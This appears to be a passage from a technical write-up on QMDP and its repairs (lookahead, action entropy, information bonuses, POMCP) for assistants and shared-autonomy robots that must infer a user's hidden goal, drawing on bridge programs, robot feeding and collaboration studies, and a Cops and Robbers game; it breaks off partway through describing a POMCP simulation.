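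If the game instead lasts for a fixed number of turns, opening a door earns an average of 50 now and listening earns −1. QMDP counts 100 for every later turn after either action, so it opens a door. Suppose there are ten turns, the tiger stays where it is, and the agent doesn't see its rewards. Opening doors blind then earns an average of 500, while listening once and opening the right door nine times earns 899. But if the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, QMDP's choice to open blind is correct, because it earns an average of 50 per turn, while listening before every opening earns 99 every two turns, or 49.5 per turn.

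Arora and colleagues' other example is a drone searching for a car on a three-by-three grid. The drone starts in the center, and the car is in one of the eight cells around it. Entering the car's cell earns 100, and any other move costs 1. The drone can also fly up to see where the car is, at a cost of 2. The search ends when the drone returns to the center or its costs exceed 5. The best plan, with an expected value of 96, is to fly up first.

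In this case QMDP makes the mistake they describe, but only narrowly. It gives flying up a value of 96 and moving to a neighboring cell a value of 96.5, so it moves. If the penalty for flying up were 1 instead of 2, its value would be 97 and QMDP would fly up first, even though a drone that knew where the car was would still never fly up.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. Arora and colleagues put the value of planning with QMDP at 34.125, which makes the loss about 62. But under the rules they give, a QMDP drone that hasn't found the car keeps moving around the edge of the grid. It can enter six of the eight cells before the search ends, and earns about 71 on average. The loss is then closer to 25, which is still large for a decision that QMDP got wrong by half a point.

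Their check is a useful warning sign. A builder who finds an informative action can then use the costs QMDP has already stored to compare the action's regret with the expected regret of the alternatives. This comparison shows whether QMDP will take the action, but not whether it is worth taking.

### The same error in card games

Card-playing programs run into the same problem, but the unknown is the other players' cards instead of the user's goal. Ginsberg's *GIB* describes a bridge program introduced in 1998. The program uses hindsight optimization in a game with an opponent. It deals the unseen cards at random many times, consistent with the bidding and play so far. For each deal, it works out how every possible play would turn out if all four hands were face up, then it picks the play with the best total across the deals.

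Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook calls the method averaging over clairvoyance. Chiarandini's *Adversarial Search* reproduces their example of a traveler choosing between two roads. Road A leads to a small heap of gold. Road B leads to a fork, with a mound of jewels one way and a fatal collision with a bus the other. If the traveler knows which way the jewels are, road B is better, whether they are on the left or the right. Averaging over the two cases therefore favors road B, even for a traveler who will have to guess at the fork.

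Taking road B incurs zero regret in either case. An action can be the best choice in every possible hidden state and still be a very bad choice for someone who doesn't know which state is the true one.

In the bridge version, two opponents are equally likely to hold a missing queen. Ginsberg considers four ways to play the hand. The first works if one opponent has the queen, the second works if the other does, the third postpones the guess, and the fourth works whoever has it. The program correctly rates the first two as successful half the time and the fourth as successful every time. But it also rates the third as successful every time, because its calculation treats the postponed guess as always correct. It therefore chooses at random between the third and the fourth.

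An assistant can face the same tie. If asking and standing still each take one turn, QMDP gives them equal estimates, and whether the assistant ever asks depends only on the tie-breaking rule. A builder can at least write that rule to favor the action that reveals more.

Ginsberg agrees with the common view that this method never suggests a play in order to gather information. He adds that because it tends to defer decisions, it often gathers some by accident, though far less than other approaches could. The course slides *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games* describe related gaps in games with several players. The method won't hide information from an opponent or pass any to a partner, because it assumes they can see everything too.

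Researchers on card games now call the underlying fault strategy fusion, a term Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave use for bridge and the German card game Skat. The planner combines strategies for different deals into one, as if the player could tell which deal was real. Ginsberg credits Ian Frank and David Basin, among others, with pointing out the method's drawbacks. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) uses bridge as a case study for algorithms that search such games.

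GIB played well despite this fault. At an invitational contest in 1998, it finished twelfth in a field of 34 of the world's best card players. On 180 bridge problems designed to teach good play, it solved 100, while Bridge Baron, an established program, solved 33. Some of GIB's mistakes came from failing to gather information, but most came from failing to combine several chances of success, as in the play that works whoever holds the queen. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) used artificial game trees to investigate which properties of a game explain why the method does so well in practice despite its theoretical faults.

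## Deciding whether the neglect matters: shared-autonomy robots

The main evidence that an assistant can neglect information gathering and still perform well comes from robot arms that people steer with a joystick. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built such a system around QMDP and tested it with people picking up objects. In a later, longer paper, Javdani and colleagues added a feeding task and a task in which the robot works beside the person. They accept that QMDP assigns no value to learning about the goal, but argue that a joystick user reveals the goal anyway.

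### How the robot chooses its help

Each goal in the system is an object with several targets, which are hand positions from which the robot can grasp it. A ball in one illustration has 16. The cost of reaching an object is the cost of reaching its lowest-cost target, so the belief has to cover only the objects. To interpret the user's pushes, the system instead uses a soft minimum, −log Σ exp(−V), where the sum runs over the object's targets and V is each target's cost. The user could be aiming for any of the targets, so the soft minimum includes them all, but it gives the most weight to those with the lowest costs.

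The hand incurs a constant cost α per unit of time while it is more than a distance δ from a target. Within that distance, the cost falls linearly to zero at the target. Javdani and colleagues chose this rule after watching users move quickly at first and then slow down to line up the hand. If the hand moves at a constant speed of 1, the total remaining cost from distance d is α(d − δ/2) outside the radius δ and αd²/(2δ) inside it.

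With a formula like this, the program needs no stored tables. It weights each object's cost by its probability, finds the direction in which the average cost falls fastest, and adds a movement in that direction to the user's own. If the hand is between a cup on the left and a box on the right, far from both, and the cup has a probability of 0.8, the movements toward the two objects partly cancel and leave 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of full assistance toward the cup. If both objects are ahead, one 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right, the forward part of the assistance is 0.71 of the full amount, whatever the probabilities.

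A standard QMDP calculation would also predict what the user will do on the way to each goal. Javdani and colleagues instead assume that the user will stop giving input and the robot will finish the task alone. This assumption makes the formula possible, and it keeps errors in the user model from distorting the costs, though they can still distort the belief. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, since a user who keeps pushing toward the goal may get there sooner than the robot would alone. In their less computationally demanding rule, Fern and colleagues assume the opposite, that the user will finish without the robot.

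The program chooses a new action every 20 milliseconds. In the thesis *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) notes that POMDP solvers for continuous actions took several seconds to choose one, which is too slow for a joystick to feel responsive.

If a robot counts its own help as evidence, the error described earlier, its belief can quickly go wrong. Many predictors use a shortcut that rates each goal by how efficient the hand's path would be if that were the goal. Suppose the hand is midway between the cup and the box, four steps from each, every step costs 1, and the cup has a probability of 0.6. The user lets go of the joystick, and the robot moves one step toward the cup. That step is on the shortest path to the cup but makes the total path to the box two steps longer, so the shortcut multiplies the odds of the cup by e², raising its probability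 to 0.92. After another step, the probability is 0.99, although the user has done nothing since letting go. Javdani and colleagues' predictor uses only the joystick input, so it leaves the probability at 0.6.

### Why the user's pushes may be enough

Javdani and colleagues assume that the user gives input continuously, and argue that the robot therefore gains information automatically when it matters. In their version of the Boltzmann user model, a push with a regret of 0 for the cup and 2 for the box multiplies the odds in favor of the cup by about 7.4. A push with the same regret for both doesn't change the odds, but in that case the same help often suits both goals, so the robot can give it without knowing which one is right.

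This argument works because the user and the robot move the same hand, and the system uses the same cost function for both. It is much weaker when they have different jobs. Suppose a cook is chopping onions for either a soup or a pie, and an assistant has to decide whether to heat the stove or the oven. Chopping is equally useful for both dishes, so it provides no evidence about which one the cook is making, but the assistant's best action depends on the dish.

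QMDP can also move the hand to an informative position by accident. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot moves to the point with the lowest average cost and waits there. If two objects are equally likely to be the goal, that point is somewhere on the line between them, where any push toward one object is also a push away from the other. A planner that accounted for the value of information might well choose the same point.

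Their other argument is that people would find deliberate information gathering frustrating. Javdani does not object to information gathering in general, and about half of the thesis is about it, with examples such as a robot that has to locate a microwave by touch before it can press a button. The methods in that half gather just enough information to make a decision.

### Grasping

The first study had ten participants, all with experience in robotics. They used two joysticks to steer a robot arm and pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with QMDP and once each with blending, an earlier predict-then-act method. Half of the participants used QMDP first. Blending mixes the user's command with an automatic command for the most likely goal, and gives the automatic command more weight as confidence in that goal rises. Here, confidence stayed at zero until the robot's hand was within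 a set distance of a target.

Participants grasped the objects faster with QMDP (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007) and leaned toward preferring it, with an average score of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (QMDP). With only ten participants, this was not significantly different from the neutral score of 4. One participant became faster with QMDP after practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

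Some participants who preferred QMDP let the robot do most of the moving and gave only enough input to correct it. One never pushed along one of the three axes, because the robot was already moving along that axis toward all the objects. Participants who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues worked out what the robot would have done if it had known the goal, and this participant sometimes pushed against that too. The participant apparently wanted to reach the same object in a different way, so better information about the goal would not have solved the problem.

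### Feeding

For the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied adults and analyzed data from 22. Participants used a commercial assistive arm, the Kinova Mico, to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The hand can move in six ways, but the joystick has only two axes, so participants had to switch between three control modes. They made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, QMDP, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose a bite itself.

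Blending took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level it required before helping, and it helped for only 31 percent of the time. With QMDP, participants finished positioning the fork in 18.5 seconds on average. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downward, which came first and was the same for every bite. QMDP helped with this from the start, whereas participants had usually turned the fork themselves by the time blending began to help.

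Participants succeeded more often with QMDP than with blending or direct control. They also finished sooner, used the joystick less and switched modes less often. Eight of the 22 never switched modes. They again felt less in control with QMDP than with blending, but this time they ranked it higher (p = 0.006). Javdani and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to give up control when the robot takes over a tedious part of the task.

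These results also cast doubt on the assumption that users give input all the time. Many participants did little until the robot had turned the fork and brought it close to all three bites, and only then pushed toward the one they wanted. Early on, the robot had little evidence of which bite the user wanted, but this did little harm because its help was useful for every bite. Participants provided the evidence when the bites began to require different movements.

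QMDP had trouble when the robot was slightly wrong about where a bite was. The robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to adjust it. The correct position was not among the goals in the robot's belief, so the robot could not infer that position from the user's pushes.

### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (2016), Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues used QMDP for a robot with its own task. Four boxes stood in a row between the robot and a person. The person tied a ribbon around each box, the robot stamped each one, and they had to avoid working on the same box at the same time. The hidden goal was the box the person was reaching for. For each possible goal, the robot's cost was the lowest cost of reaching any of the other boxes.

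Each of 28 participants worked with three versions of the robot. One used QMDP, and another, predict-then-act, waited until it was 50 percent sure which box the person had chosen, then chose a different one and stopped monitoring the person. The third stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. Pellegrinelli and colleagues counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimeters of the person's. Among the 26 participants whose ratings they analyzed, none had a collision with QMDP, eight did with predict-then-act, and twelve did with the fixed order.

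Participants were idle for 0.46 seconds on average with QMDP, compared with 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. But QMDP took the longest overall, at 65.9 seconds against 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for the fixed order. Pellegrinelli and colleagues found no significant difference in total time between QMDP and predict-then-act. Javdani and colleagues reanalyzed the results with a less strict correction for multiple comparisons and found QMDP significantly slower. They note that the other methods could use a more optimized motion planner. Participants rated the robot lower if they had experienced a collision, but otherwise ratings did not depend significantly on the method.

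This study can't show whether neglecting information gathering matters. In its model, the person moves the same way whatever the robot does, so the robot learns just as much whichever box it reaches for. Pellegrinelli and colleagues give this as a reason for using QMDP. The assumption is only approximately true, since a person who sees the robot reaching for one box may choose another, but a planner that used their model would still have no informative action to take.

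### What the comparisons leave open

These three studies compared QMDP with direct control, full autonomy, a fixed sequence and predict-then-act assistance. None of these alternatives asks a question or moves the robot in order to learn the goal. The results are good evidence that a robot should help with several goals at once instead of waiting until it is sure of one. They don't show whether a planner that sought information would have done better than QMDP, or whether people would have found it annoying. Brooks and Szafir later tested such a planner for shared autonomy, in 2019.

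Before each attempt in the feeding study, except those with full autonomy, the researchers asked participants which bite they wanted, so that they could check whether the participants got it. The robot didn't use the answer. Javdani and colleagues argue that users often can't state a goal precisely, for example when choosing where to put an object down, and cite earlier findings that requiring explicit communication makes collaboration less effective. But with three bites on a plate, participants could evidently state their goal, so a version of the robot that used the answer would have been a useful comparison.

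The full-autonomy condition gives a rough idea of how much time the robot could have saved by knowing the goal. In that condition, the robot chose its own bite, so it had nothing to infer, and it finished significantly faster than participants did with QMDP. The difference probably overstates the benefit of knowing the goal, because it includes time that people spent steering and making small adjustments. Those adjustments may have been worthwhile, since the average success rate was slightly, though not significantly, higher with QMDP.

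Javdani and colleagues also write that, in research they cite, QMDP performed about as well as methods that explicitly gather information. That research involved no human user. In *Pre- and Post-Contact Policy Decomposition for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa (2014) studied a robot hand that pushes an object into position for a grasp, guided by touch sensors. Their planner searches for a path to follow before the hand makes contact, then switches to a policy computed in advance. It grasped the object sooner and more reliably than a baseline policy, which Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa (2016) identify as QMDP in the journal version of the paper.

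That result is evidence against QMDP, at least for the task as a whole. Javdani and colleagues may have meant a narrower comparison, perhaps only of the stage after contact, when touch readings arrive without extra effort. Before contact, the hand has to move to the right place to feel anything, much as an assistant may have to walk to the board to read an order. A robot gets evidence much more readily from a user who keeps pushing a joystick than from an object it has yet to touch.

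### How much free evidence is enough

The drinks example can show how often a user must react before an assistant can do without asking. Suppose the user now reacts to some drinks, and each serving reveals the preference with probability f. Let x = 1 − f be the probability that it reveals nothing. An assistant that never asks has an expected loss of 2 on the first serving. On the second, it still has to guess only if the first revealed nothing, so the expected loss is 2x. Over five servings, the total is

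2(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)

The table gives this total for several values of f, along with the total for 100 servings.

| Chance that a serving reveals the preference | Expected loss over 5 servings | Expected loss over 100 servings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Asking at the start always loses 3, so with five servings, never asking is better when f is above about 0.66. QMDP never asks at this penalty, which is the wrong choice when f is below that point. The mistake adds 0.9 to the expected loss when f is 0.5 and 5.2 when f is 0.1.

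Serving one drink and then, if there is no reaction, asking doesn't change the break-even point. That plan loses 2 + 3x, which is less than 3 only if x is below one third, and in that range it is better not to ask at all. When f is 1, QMDP's assumption is correct because the assistant will know the goal after its next serving, so its estimate of 2 equals its actual expected loss.

Suppose instead that the user reacts only to wrong drinks, complaining about each with probability f. The assistant can serve tea until it hears a complaint, then switch to coffee. Half the time, the user wants tea and the assistant loses nothing. Otherwise, it loses 4 on every serving until the first complaint. The expected total loss is the same as before, so the break-even point is too.

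Free evidence also caps the expected loss from a long interaction at 2/f, however many drinks the assistant serves. Without it, every extra serving would add 2. As a rough guide for long-lasting preferences, a builder can divide the expected loss from one uninformed decision by the chance that the decision will reveal the goal, and have the assistant ask only if the question's penalty is smaller than the result.

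### Suggestions that the user can ignore

Evidence that the assistant gets without having to seek it is especially useful when mistakes do little harm. The entropy guarantee described earlier, which Fern and Tadepalli prove in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), applies to an assistant whose suggestions the user can ignore.

The assistant follows a greedy rule that doesn't plan ahead. It removes every goal that the user's actions have ruled out and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining goals unchanged. It then suggests the action that is most likely to be acceptable, given those probabilities. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the user is to choose each acceptable action.

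Each rejection still removes at least half of the remaining probability, even if several actions would be acceptable for the same goal. If the suggestion was acceptable for goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection rules out all of those goals. Otherwise, the user's own action was acceptable for goals with less than half of it, and only those goals remain.

The guarantee also limits the value of information. With eight equally likely goals, asking about the goal can save at most three bad suggestions on average. In some problems, no assistant could do much better than the guarantee. Fern and Tadepalli describe a path that splits in two at each step, with one goal at the end of each branch. With eight equally likely goals, there are three splits, and any assistant will guess wrong at half of them on average, making 1.5 bad suggestions.

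The proof assumes the user never makes mistakes. If the user rejects a good suggestion by accident, the assistant removes the true goal and can't restore it. The proof also assumes the user can ignore bad suggestions, such as an unwanted folder shortcut on a screen. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot arm that moves the wrong way, because the user has to push it back.

### Checks before choosing a planner

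To check whether users reveal enough about their goals without being asked, builders can run the QMDP assistant on many simulated users and compare its average total penalty with that of an assistant that knows the goal from the start. Information about the goal can't reduce the average penalty by more than the difference, so the assistant shouldn't ask a question whose own penalty is larger. In the drinks example, asking carries a penalty of 3. The difference is 2.7 when f is 0.75, so the assistant shouldn't ask, but it is 3.9 when f is 0.5, so asking might help.

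The reliability of the result depends on how closely the simulated users behave like real ones. Some of them should let go of the joystick and wait, as people did in the feeding study. Real users may also give less input as they come to trust the robot, or more if they dislike what it is doing. Javdani's thesis includes a method for learning how users change when they receive assistance, and a builder could repeat the test with data on those changes.

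Whether the user can undo a mistake also matters. If a robot arm moves the wrong way for 20 milliseconds, the user loses at most about 40 milliseconds, including the time to move back. Pouring a drink or sending a message is much harder to undo. QMDP accounts for this if the mistake would come from its next action. For example, if the penalty for a wrong drink were 8 instead of 4, serving at even odds would have an expected loss of 4, and QMDP would ask. The danger is a series of steps that suit every goal but end in a forced guess, like the traveler's road to the fork. Builders should look for these forced guesses and check that the user is likely to reveal the goal before the assistant reaches them.

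Adding a question to the robot's list of actions won't help if the planner makes a new choice every 20 milliseconds. QMDP assumes that uncertainty about the goal will disappear by the next choice, so it compares the time needed to ask with the 40 milliseconds that a wrong movement could waste. It would never choose a question that took two seconds, even if the answer would save ten. The builder would need a separate rule that decides when to ask based on how the question would affect the whole task.

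Finally, a builder should check how many decisions one answer would improve. In the feeding study, an answer would have helped with only one bite, but a preference about how close the fork may come to the user's face would apply to every meal. If the user reacts to half of the assistant's mistakes, the assistant will soon learn the preference without asking, so not asking matters little. QMDP is much riskier when each mistake is too small for the user to complain about and the assistant will keep making it for months.

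## Cheap repairs to QMDP

Three common repairs correct some of QMDP's errors while keeping its main advantage, the stored cost Q_g(x, a) of every action for every known goal. They change only how the assistant uses these costs. With lookahead, the assistant simulates a few belief updates before using the stored costs. With action entropy, it gathers information when the likely goals have different best actions. An information bonus lowers an action's estimated cost if the action is likely to make the assistant more certain.

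### Lookahead

QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal after its next action. Lookahead postpones that assumption by k steps. For each action, the planner lists the observations that could follow, works out how probable each one is and updates the belief for each. It repeats this k times, then estimates the remaining cost at the end of every branch as

min over a of [ Σ b′(g) · Q_g(x′, a) ]

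This is the cost of the single lowest-cost action under the updated belief b′. The planner then works backward, averaging over observations and choosing the lowest-cost action at each earlier step. With k = 0, the method is plain QMDP.

It may seem simpler to use the average known-goal optimum, Σ b′(g) · V_g(x′), at the end of each branch, but this undoes the repair. Let o be what the assistant observes after action a, including the new situation x′. With k = 1, the estimate for a is then

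Σ b(g) · C(x, a, g) + Σ P(o) · [ Σ b′(g) · V_g(x′) ]

where the sum outside the brackets runs over observations. By Bayes' rule, P(o) · b′(g) equals b(g) · P(o | g), because both are the probability that the goal is g and the assistant observes o. Substituting gives

Σ b(g) · [ C(x, a, g) + Σ P(o | g) · V_g(x′) ] = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

which is the QMDP estimate exactly. The updated beliefs differ from one another, but they average out to the original belief, so a planner that only takes averages gains nothing from the update. Taking the cheapest single action first prevents this. If the updated belief is sharp, one action suits nearly all of the probability and the estimate falls.

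In the drinks example, let c be the penalty for asking. Plain QMDP asks when c is below 2. With one update, the estimated loss from asking is still c, because the assistant will know the goal afterwards. The estimated loss from serving rises to 4, because it counts one uninformed serving now and another at the end of the branch. The assistant therefore asks when c is below 4. In the original example c is 3, so the assistant now asks, and its total loss falls from 10 to 3.

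Each further update adds one more uninformed serving to the comparison, so after k updates the assistant asks the user a question when c is below 2(k + 1). After four updates this limit reaches 10, the true value of the answer, and it stays there with further updates.

Lookahead takes a lot of computation when the benefit of an answer builds up slowly. With 100 servings, an answer would save 200, but the assistant must look ten updates ahead before it will accept a penalty of 21. Looking that far ahead can produce tens of millions of branches, although the planner can skip many of them. The experiments in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* favor methods that search likely outcomes whose long-term values are still very uncertain.

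### How lookahead can go in circles

Each extra update moves the estimate closer to the true optimal cost or leaves it unchanged, but the assistant's behavior can still get worse. In the version where the order is on a board two steps from the counter and each step carries a penalty of 1.2, a QMDP assistant never walks to the board. It serves five drinks without knowing the order, with an expected loss of 10.

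With one update, the estimate for serving is 4. The estimate for stepping toward the board is only 2.4, because the planner assumes that the assistant can step out, turn back and know the order by the time it reaches the counter. So the assistant steps out, but one step from the counter it still does not know the order. Going on to the board and returning would add 3.6, while turning back has an estimate of 3.2 (1.2 for the step and 2 for an uninformed serving). The assistant therefore returns to the counter, where it has the same estimates as before and steps out again. It never serves a drink, so its loss grows without limit. With three updates, it reaches the board.

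The planner goes in circles because it evaluates its later actions as if it would soon learn the goal and act on it. When the time comes to take those actions, it looks ahead again and chooses different ones.

Delays with a small penalty cause the same problem. If waiting carries a penalty of 0.5, the assistant keeps waiting unless the planner looks at least six updates ahead. At that depth, seven waits appear to carry a total penalty of 3.5, compared with 3 for asking. Looking one update ahead also doesn't help with the question whose answer is right only 55 percent of the time. The assistant keeps asking it as long as it does under QMDP, and its expected loss is still about 20.

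### Action entropy

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996), in *Acting Uncertainty*, tested several quick rules for steering a mobile robot, both in simulation and on a real robot. One of them, action entropy, starts from the fact that uncertainty matters only if it affects what to do. For an assistant, it works like this:

1. For each goal, look up the best action.
2. Give each action a weight w(a), the total probability of the goals for which it is best.
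3. Compute the entropy of these weights, −Σ w(a) · log w(a).
4. If the entropy is below a threshold, take the action with the most weight. Otherwise, take the action that is expected to leave the belief with the lowest entropy.

If a user is equally likely to want green tea or black tea, the belief has an entropy of one bit. But the best first action for either tea is to switch on the kettle, so the action entropy is zero and the assistant switches it on. It can ask which tea the user wants while the water heats. If the choice is between tea and coffee, which are made in different machines, the action entropy is one bit and the assistant asks first.

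The rule doesn't take the penalty for asking into account. In the drinks example, the assistant asks at even odds both when the penalty is 3 and when it is 30. It also asks when only one serving remains, even though the answer is then no longer worth the penalty. The threshold can't correct this, because it depends on how evenly the goals are split between actions and not on how bad a mistake would be.

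Action entropy also considers only the next action. The traveler would take the road to the fork without asking for directions, because that road is best wherever the jewels are. This does no harm if the traveler can still ask at the fork, but if the last person who knew the way was at the start, there will be no one left to ask.

### A bonus for reducing uncertainty

Another repair subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of each action, say w for every bit by which the action is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief. In the drinks example, an answer provides one bit, so asking scores 3 − w and serving scores 2. If w is above 1, the assistant asks.

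That fixes the problem with five servings left, but it also makes the assistant ask when there is only one. No weight gives the right choice in both cases, because the answer is worth 2 per remaining serving, while the entropy is always one bit.

A bonus can also make the assistant ask useless questions. Suppose it can ask the user's favorite color once, at a penalty of 0.5, and considers eight colors equally likely. The answer provides three bits, so the question has a score of 0.5 − 3w. Any weight high enough to make the assistant ask about the drink brings this score below −2.5. An assistant that already knows the user wants tea would therefore ask about the color before serving it, though the answer can't help it choose a drink. With w just above 1, it would ask even if the penalty were 3.

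Lookahead assigns no value to learning the color, because none of the stored costs depends on it. Action entropy prevents the unnecessary color question only if the assistant already knows the drink. There is then no disagreement between actions, so the assistant serves the drink. If both the drink and the color are unknown, the disagreement over drinks triggers a search for information, and the assistant asks about the color first because that question reduces the entropy of the belief the most. A builder can prevent this by choosing the question expected to reduce the entropy of the action weights, or by leaving the color out of the belief.

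Melo and Ribeiro (2005), in *The Use of Transition Entropy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, add the bonus, an entropy term, to the rewards of the known-state problem before solving it, so the stored values already favor actions that gather information. This probably suits an assistant less well than a robot that keeps losing track of its position, because a user's goal doesn't change from step to step.

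### Probing drivers and joystick users

The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built for autonomous cars uses a bonus of this kind. In rewards, its objective at each step is

H(b) − H(b′) + λ · (task reward)

where H is the entropy of the belief about the other driver, and λ is the weight they set by experiment. The planner searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands with the highest expected total over a short horizon, and plans afresh at every time step. To predict the other driver's response, it assumes that the driver knows the car's planned sequence and responds in the best way for a reward function learned from recorded driving. The distracted version of that function gives less weight to avoiding collisions.

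Besides nudging toward the next lane, the car learned about drivers by braking in front of them and by inching into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against it in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They paid attention to the road in some runs and played a phone game in others. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's for both attentive and distracted drivers (p < 0.0001 for each). The task reward also led the car to move back into its own lane, or reverse to make room at the intersection, when the driver was distracted.

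The study measured how accurate the belief was, but not whether the car's trip became faster or safer. Sadigh and colleagues also point out that probing might change the trait it is meant to measure, for example if a defensive driver becomes more aggressive after a nudge. In a later simulation study, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that used what it learned by probing did better than one that learned passively, both in the driver's experience and in overall performance. Like the earlier planner, its planner used a hand-designed objective for probing and assumed that the driver's hidden traits stay fixed.

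The closest test for shared autonomy is by Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*. Their robot balances moving toward the goal it has inferred so far with moving to positions where the user's next input will provide a lot of information about the goal. They compared it with direct control and with a conventional shared-autonomy robot that only moved toward the inferred goal.

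The users were multitasking, which favors a robot that seeks information, because a busy person gives fewer inputs that reveal the goal. This weakens the argument that the user's input provides enough evidence anyway. Both forms of shared autonomy identified the goal sooner than was possible from the inputs under direct control, and both finished the task faster. Brooks and Szafir report tradeoffs between the two forms and no overall winner, so even with distracted users, the bonus did not clearly beat a robot that did not try to gather information.

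### Cops and Robbers

Macindoe compared lookahead and action entropy in the video game Cops and Robbers. A human player and a computer-controlled sidekick chase robbers through a maze. Catching a robber takes both cops, and the sidekick doesn't know which robber the human is after. The human moves first, then the sidekick, then the robbers. A robber runs if a cop comes within two squares.

Some mazes have one-way doors. If the sidekick goes through the wrong one, it may need a long detour to get back, or may not get back at all. Instead of moving, it can ask the human which robber to chase, but then both lose a turn. It can also pass, which uses only its own turn and lets it get some evidence from the human's next move. A sidekick using QMDP has little reason to ask, because passing usually uses fewer turns.

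The experiment used five maps, each designed so that the human's first moves were consistent with chasing more than one robber. Macindoe ran 1,000 games on each map with each of four planners: QMDP, action entropy, one-step lookahead, and a planner that acted for the most likely goal. All four chose each move in under 20 milliseconds. The human player was a program that took the shortest path to its robber, made a random move 10 percent of the time and usually answered questions truthfully.

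Action entropy clearly helped on two of the five maps. On the third map, the human's moves could stay ambiguous for six steps or more. The sidekick asked at once, so it could start cornering the right robber earlier. On the fifth, the sidekick had to choose between an east and a west door, and by asking first it took the best route almost every time. The QMDP sidekick waited to see what the human would do. Meanwhile, the human went up a central corridor, which led to a much longer chase.

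Asking was less useful on the other maps with doors. On the fourth map, QMDP did best overall because it waited until the human had shown which way to go. On the second, action entropy sometimes asked when the human's next moves would have revealed the answer anyway. All four planners also did badly on that map with one of the robbers, even when they identified it correctly, because they mispredicted how the human would pursue it. They expected the human to go around the other side and trap it, but the simulated human followed the sidekick.

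The gains may also somewhat overstate the benefit of action entropy. Macindoe chose its threshold, 0.6, because it gave the best results on the test maps. A builder would have to set the threshold for a new map or a new user without knowing the results.

### The endless questions

One-step lookahead did worse than expected because it sometimes asked the same question forever. On the second map, this happened when the human was chasing the blue robber. The sidekick reached a one-way door and calculated that going through would be a disaster if the human wanted a different robber, so it asked first. No answer ever made it sure enough to go through, so it kept asking. With only one step of lookahead, it could not predict that the next answer would be no more decisive than the last.

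The sidekick's model of the human may have made this worse. When updating its belief, the sidekick assumed a 10 percent chance at every step that the human had switched robbers, so some doubt returned each turn no matter how often the human repeated the answer.

The loop on the fifth map had a different cause. After the human made a random move, the sidekick planned to go through the west door but predicted that the human was about to step back into the central corridor. It asked a question to keep the human in place, because answering took up the human's turn. Their positions stayed the same, so it asked again on the next turn. As in the drinks example, the question was a way to wait, and the answer hardly mattered.

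Macindoe describes the lookahead planner as using the average known-goal value after its one update. If that value had been calculated exactly and with a single model of the human, the planner would have made the same choices as QMDP. The two planners behaved differently, perhaps partly because the stored values assumed that the human never switched robbers, while the belief update allowed for it. The results are therefore a poor test of lookahead that uses the value of the best single action, although the walk to the board shows that this version can go in circles too.

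A limit on the number of questions within a given time would break such loops. Macindoe suggested but did not test one for action entropy, which can also get stuck if the answers never bring the entropy below the threshold. A limit doesn't help the assistant choose which questions are worth asking, and it can block a second question that would have resolved the uncertainty. The thesis instead uses POMCP, a tree search that can look ahead to the end of the game. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012) had already used it for a sidekick in a pursuit game.

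### When mistakes are easy to undo

The planners differed much less when the sidekick could easily recover from a wrong guess. Macindoe also tested them on two maps of the ghost-hunting game from the CAPIR study, in which a dog herds ghosts toward the player. All four did about equally well. The dog could turn around at any time, so it lost only a few moves by heading for the wrong ghost.

But the dog couldn't ask questions, so those maps couldn't show whether asking would have been worthwhile. The first Cops and Robbers map is more informative because it had no doors but allowed questions. On that map, the action-entropy sidekick asked slightly more than once per game on average, and lookahead asked in about a third of games. Both caught the robber about as quickly as QMDP, because the time saved by knowing the target roughly made up for the turns spent asking.

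## Tree search over beliefs with POMCP

A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead searches every branch equally and often stops before the benefit of an answer appears. Partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP, instead simulates many interactions and extends the branches where simulated costs are low. Silver and Veness (2010) developed it in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* from Monte Carlo tree search, which had already done very well in fully visible games such as Go. POMCP needs no entropy bonus and no threshold for asking. With enough simulations, its estimate of the cost of asking a question approaches the true cost, which includes how much the answer reduces later costs.

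### One simulation

POMCP builds a tree of histories. A history lists the actions the assistant has taken and the responses it has seen. For each history h in the tree, the planner counts its visits, N(h). For each action a that could come next, it keeps a count N(h, a) and the average cost from that point on, V(h, a). One simulation for an assistant goes like this:

1. Draw a goal g at random from the current belief.
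2. Choose the assistant's action. If some actions are still untried at this history, try one of them. Otherwise take the action with the lowest V(h, a) − c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a)).
3. Let the user model respond as a user with goal g would, and update the situation.
4. Follow the branch for that action and response. If it leads to a history already in the tree, go back to step 2.
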